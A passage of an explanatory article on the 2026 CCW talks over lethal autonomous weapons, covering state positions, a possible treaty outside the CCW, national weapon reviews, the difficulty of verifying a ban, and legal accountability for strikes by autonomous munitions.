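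The restriction would also have made the classification of the Zaporizhzhia drone much more important. If the filling station had been supplying army vehicles, its use might have made it a lawful target, but its tanks would still not have been military by nature. With the ICRC's rule in the text, Russia could have attacked them with a piloted drone but not an autonomous one, and the legality of the strike could have depended on whether its planners had chosen a group of tanks or only a class.

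## Will states accept such rules, and could they be enforced?

Most states say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, and any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to spend two more years working on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Like-minded states could write a stricter treaty outside the CCW, probably without the main producers. Either treaty would be hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a munition whether a person or its software picks the target.

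### From expert meetings to a draft text

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE. Much of the argument since then has been about what the GGE is allowed to produce.

In 2021 the parties told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The United States had wanted to spend two years on a "code of conduct", but Human Rights Watch (2021) reported little support for that. In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without specifying what kind of instrument. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suspected that the mandate ran until 2026 in order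 to keep the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, from working on the subject.

States nearly failed to agree even on the non-binding elements. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition still made agreement doubtful on the last day of the talks. Both governments joined the consensus that night, after states had cut several provisions. Their consent is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a treaty with the same content.

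By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and Human Rights Watch noted that 70 of them were CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 supporting parties in August. Seventy is about 55 per cent of the membership, enough to win a vote but far short of consensus.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiating rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026). France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Russia Blocks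 UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

Guidelines that took five years to write, until late 2031, might describe munitions that armies had already replaced. These weapons can change within months. Russia's V2U, for example, apparently went from having a radio modem to having none in about four months in 2025.

The conference stalled on its first morning, 16 November. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. IBTimes UK describes a narrower demand, that observers speak only at the end, and says no other state supported it. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, moved the discussion behind closed doors. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged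 use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. That motive is plausible, but Russia's delegate promised "full, positive and constructive support".

The dispute took up more than a day of the conference's debating time. It forced Thoeni to cancel some formal meetings, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that procedural disagreements had also kept the parties from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention, Anews reported.

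Head Topics reported on Friday that the talks had collapsed, but negotiators reached a compromise at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. They had spent much of the night on a few words. Thoeni said some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS gives the replacement as "develop", while the Los Angeles Times has "elaborate". These are probably the same word, since RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either.

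The 2021 mandate already required the GGE to elaborate "possible measures". The GGE must now elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Nakamitsu said that the path to a binding agreement "is still open". A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Both assessments seem fair, because the parties now have a specific task and a date, 2028, but each can still refuse the result.

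### How many states want binding rules?

Reports of the conference give very different numbers of supporters because they count different things.

| Number of states | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | A strict timetable for negotiating binding rules | IBTimes UK |
| 76 | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| About 100 | Binding rules within a short time | Business Standard |
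| 130 | A binding agreement | Stop Killer Robots |
| 163 | A UN resolution calling for negotiations | The Straits Times |

The highest number comes from a vote in October 2026 in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. A government risks little by voting there, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are not binding. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

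The committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in November 2023, also had five votes against, with 164 in favour. By 2026, India, Mali and Niger had dropped their opposition, while the United States, Israel and North Korea had joined Russia and Belarus in opposition. The full Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Total support has barely changed, but the United States, which opposed neither of those earlier resolutions, now openly opposes negotiations. The text may explain some of this shift, since supporting negotiations is a bigger step for a government than supporting discussion.

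Reports also disagree about who the opponents are. Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel, while RTS names only the first two. Human Rights Watch's 2025 list of states that had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty adds India. The October vote is firmer evidence than these lists, but a state can be reluctant without voting no. Turkey was not among the five states that voted no, although its delegate had said in September that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a treaty. The political scientist Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

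States with large arms industries may still support binding rules. France, Germany and Italy all have such industries, and IBTimes UK lists them among the states that wanted a strict timetable for the rules.

Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so opponents such as the United States could let others adopt one on autonomous weapons and stay out. The United States still has reasons to resist, because a protocol would give allies and courts a standard by which to criticise American weapons, and its rules might become customary law if enough states followed them out of a sense of legal duty. In September, Turkey explicitly ruled out that reading of the elements.

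### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters frustrated by the need for consensus could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The CCW's 2006 review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing states to Oslo, and in May 2008 they adopted a treaty in Dublin that prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring these weapons. Because the talks took place outside the CCW, states that disliked the text could stay away but not block it.

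The General Assembly could also open negotiations by a majority vote. A treaty made outside the CCW could cover police use of such weapons, which Fortune (2021) described as beyond the CCW's remit. After the November result, Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials wanted states to consider a new process.

Critics doubt that such a treaty would change much. *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (Anews, 2021) reports diplomats' warnings that a ban would be of little use if only states that do not make autonomous weapons joined it. The article also describes landmines and cluster munitions as "practically outlawed worldwide", which is too optimistic. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their current war, and the United States began supplying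 them to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Lithuania, which felt threatened by Russia, became the first country to leave the treaty.

The treaty banning cluster munitions is still a useful precedent. More than a hundred states have given up these weapons, and those with stockpiles have destroyed nearly all of them. Even producers outside the treaty lost customers. A similar ban on some autonomous munitions would shrink the export market for companies like IAI and could discourage US allies from buying or hosting such weapons. It would have little effect on weapons that Russia builds for its own war.

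A ban on autonomous munitions would also be harder to enforce through public criticism than a ban on cluster bombs. Reporters can photograph a cluster bomb's remains and identify the weapon from their shape, but a munition that chose its own target may leave the same fragments as one that a pilot steered.

### National reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires each state party to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. According to a United Nations record, Australia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that such reviews were "a critical guardrail" and announced a second expert workshop on reviewing weapons with autonomous functions.

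For a loitering munition, reviewers would have to ask which objects its software recognises, how often the software is wrong, and in what surroundings the military intends to use it. They might approve a radar-homing munition for a stretch of open sea and forbid its use near a civil airport. Their approval is reliable only if the tests behind it are, and a state that buys munitions abroad may depend on the manufacturer's figures. A later software update can also make an approved weapon behave differently.

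Governments carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them, so other states cannot tell whether a review was strict or even took place. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a second check by requiring, in its 2023 version, that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. It also requires realistic tests, and new tests after important software changes. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, so a munition intended for use with an operator could avoid it even if its hardware could support more autonomy.

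The directive is more detailed than most published national policies, and an American commander who ignored it could face discipline. But other countries cannot enforce it, and a president or defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, which they could not do with a treaty.

### Why a breach would be hard to prove

Arms inspectors usually count things they can see, such as missile silos or bombers. Suppose a treaty banned munitions that select people as targets, and inspectors visited a depot holding 1,000 camera-guided drones.

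Anyone checking compliance would first look at the airframes, but would learn little from them. Russia's Molniya has flown with a remote pilot, with a simple tracker and apparently with target-selection software, and all three versions look much alike. A missing antenna would suggest that no one controls the drone in flight, but an antenna does not prove that anyone uses it.

The inspectors would then need to read the software. States treat recognition software as a military secret and would probably refuse. If a state did allow access, the inspectors could check a sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of the 1,000 drones carry banned software. A random sample of 20 would miss all 50 about 35 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 4 per cent. But after the inspectors left, technicians could load the banned software onto every drone in the depot.

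Investigators who arrive after an attack would face the same obstacles as the investigators at Zaporizhzhia. A munition without a radio link leaves no operator's video, and its computer may be destroyed or unreadable.

Tracing components is difficult too. The small Nvidia computers found in Russian drones also run factory robots and farm machines. A manufacturer may know its distributor and the distributor's customer, but a reseller two or three steps further on can ship a few hundred units to an army without the manufacturer or distributor knowing. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even create some autonomous weapons. If so, governments would have to monitor far more than arms factories.

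### What could make checking easier

Armies could keep records that are difficult to change unnoticed. Before each launch, the control station would store the target profile, the search area, the time limit, the software version and the approving officer's name in a file. It would then send an outside body only the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal nothing about the mission but would no longer match if anyone edited the file. If the munition later hit a bus, the army could hand over the file, and investigators could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it since launch.

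This method would work even for a munition without a radio link, because the most important decisions come before launch. It would show what the crew authorised but not what the software detected in the last seconds of flight. A government could also launch munitions without registering them or refuse to release the file. The method is therefore most useful to states that want to show they obeyed the rules, and to their military prosecutors.

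Independent laboratories could certify munitions, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. They could test recognition software against civilian vehicles and decoys, and check that an operator's abort command works. Certification would give buyers better information than the manufacturer's marketing does. Munitions would need recertification after every significant update, and drones that soldiers assemble near the front would probably never reach a laboratory.

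A standing team of investigators could examine wreckage after suspicious attacks. Chemical weapons inspectors can test soil and blood samples to show whether someone used sarin. Drone investigators would have no equally reliable test, since code on a recovered computer may not have been active during the flight. They could still compare wreckage from many attacks, and a pattern across 50 drones would be stronger evidence than one damaged chip.

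Controls on supply could require sellers to know their customers and report unusually large orders. These measures raise costs and delay deliveries, but they seldom stop an army that needs only one small computer per drone and can switch to another model. Export licences for complete munitions are easier to enforce because the companies that build large ones, such as the Harpy, are few and well known. That advantage is shrinking as more companies enter the market.

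A treaty can be useful without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers doesn't provide for any, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely. But armies had little need to blind soldiers permanently, whereas they have a strong reason to use munitions that work without an operator, because jamming can cut the operator's link. States would be more likely to cheat on a ban on these munitions, so weak verification matters more.

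### Who answers for an unlawful strike

The UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the November conference. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that the commander remains accountable because "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". She is right that the duty lies with the commander, but prosecutors may still be unable to convict anyone.

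Criminal courts look at what a person did and knew. A planner who deliberately sends a munition against civilians commits a war crime, whichever part of the flight the software controls. A commander may also be guilty if she releases one over a town knowing that it cannot tell a bus from an army truck and so will strike civilians or lawful targets almost at random. Guilt is harder to establish when nobody intended the result, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough, but simple carelessness usually is not.

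Command responsibility does not solve this problem. It makes a commander liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. A munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so if the crew committed none either, she cannot be liable in this way. A court would instead have to examine her own decision to launch.

State responsibility covers more cases than individual criminal liability. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. A victim's government must show that the attack broke a rule, for instance because the attackers took too few precautions, but it need not show that any particular soldier was guilty.

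| What happened | Could a person be guilty of a war crime? | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Planners deliberately send a munition to attack civilians | Yes | Yes |
| A commander launches over a town, knowing the software cannot recognise civilian vehicles | Probably | Yes |
| A commander trusts test results that an official has exaggerated, and the munition hits a bus | Probably not the commander; the official may have broken national law | Probably, if proper checks would have revealed the problem |
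| Everyone takes reasonable care, but the software makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen | No | Perhaps not, since the attack may not have broken the law |

Criminal law has a real gap in the third case. Designers, testers, buyers and commanders may each have made a small mistake that does not amount to a war crime. National law can fill part of the gap, because armies can punish negligence and dereliction of duty.

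Similar gaps in accountability exist when people make every decision. After the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone involved. A person had chosen that target and approved the strike, so keeping an operator in the loop does not guarantee that someone will be held accountable for a mistake. But it does give investigators a person to question and usually a video to watch.

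State responsibility is also hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and many governments have not. Eight years after an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It did not accept legal liability, and Iran withdrew its case before the court ruled.

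Autonomy may also make some excuses harder to defend. A commander can call one operator's mistake an isolated error, but she cannot say the same of a flaw in the software that all her munitions carry. If she learns that one of them has struck a tractor by mistake and keeps launching the same model over farmland, she can no longer claim that another such strike was unforeseeable. Prosecutors would have to prove that the report of the first strike reached her, so an army's duty to investigate and record its mistakes may matter as much as the wording of the criminal law.
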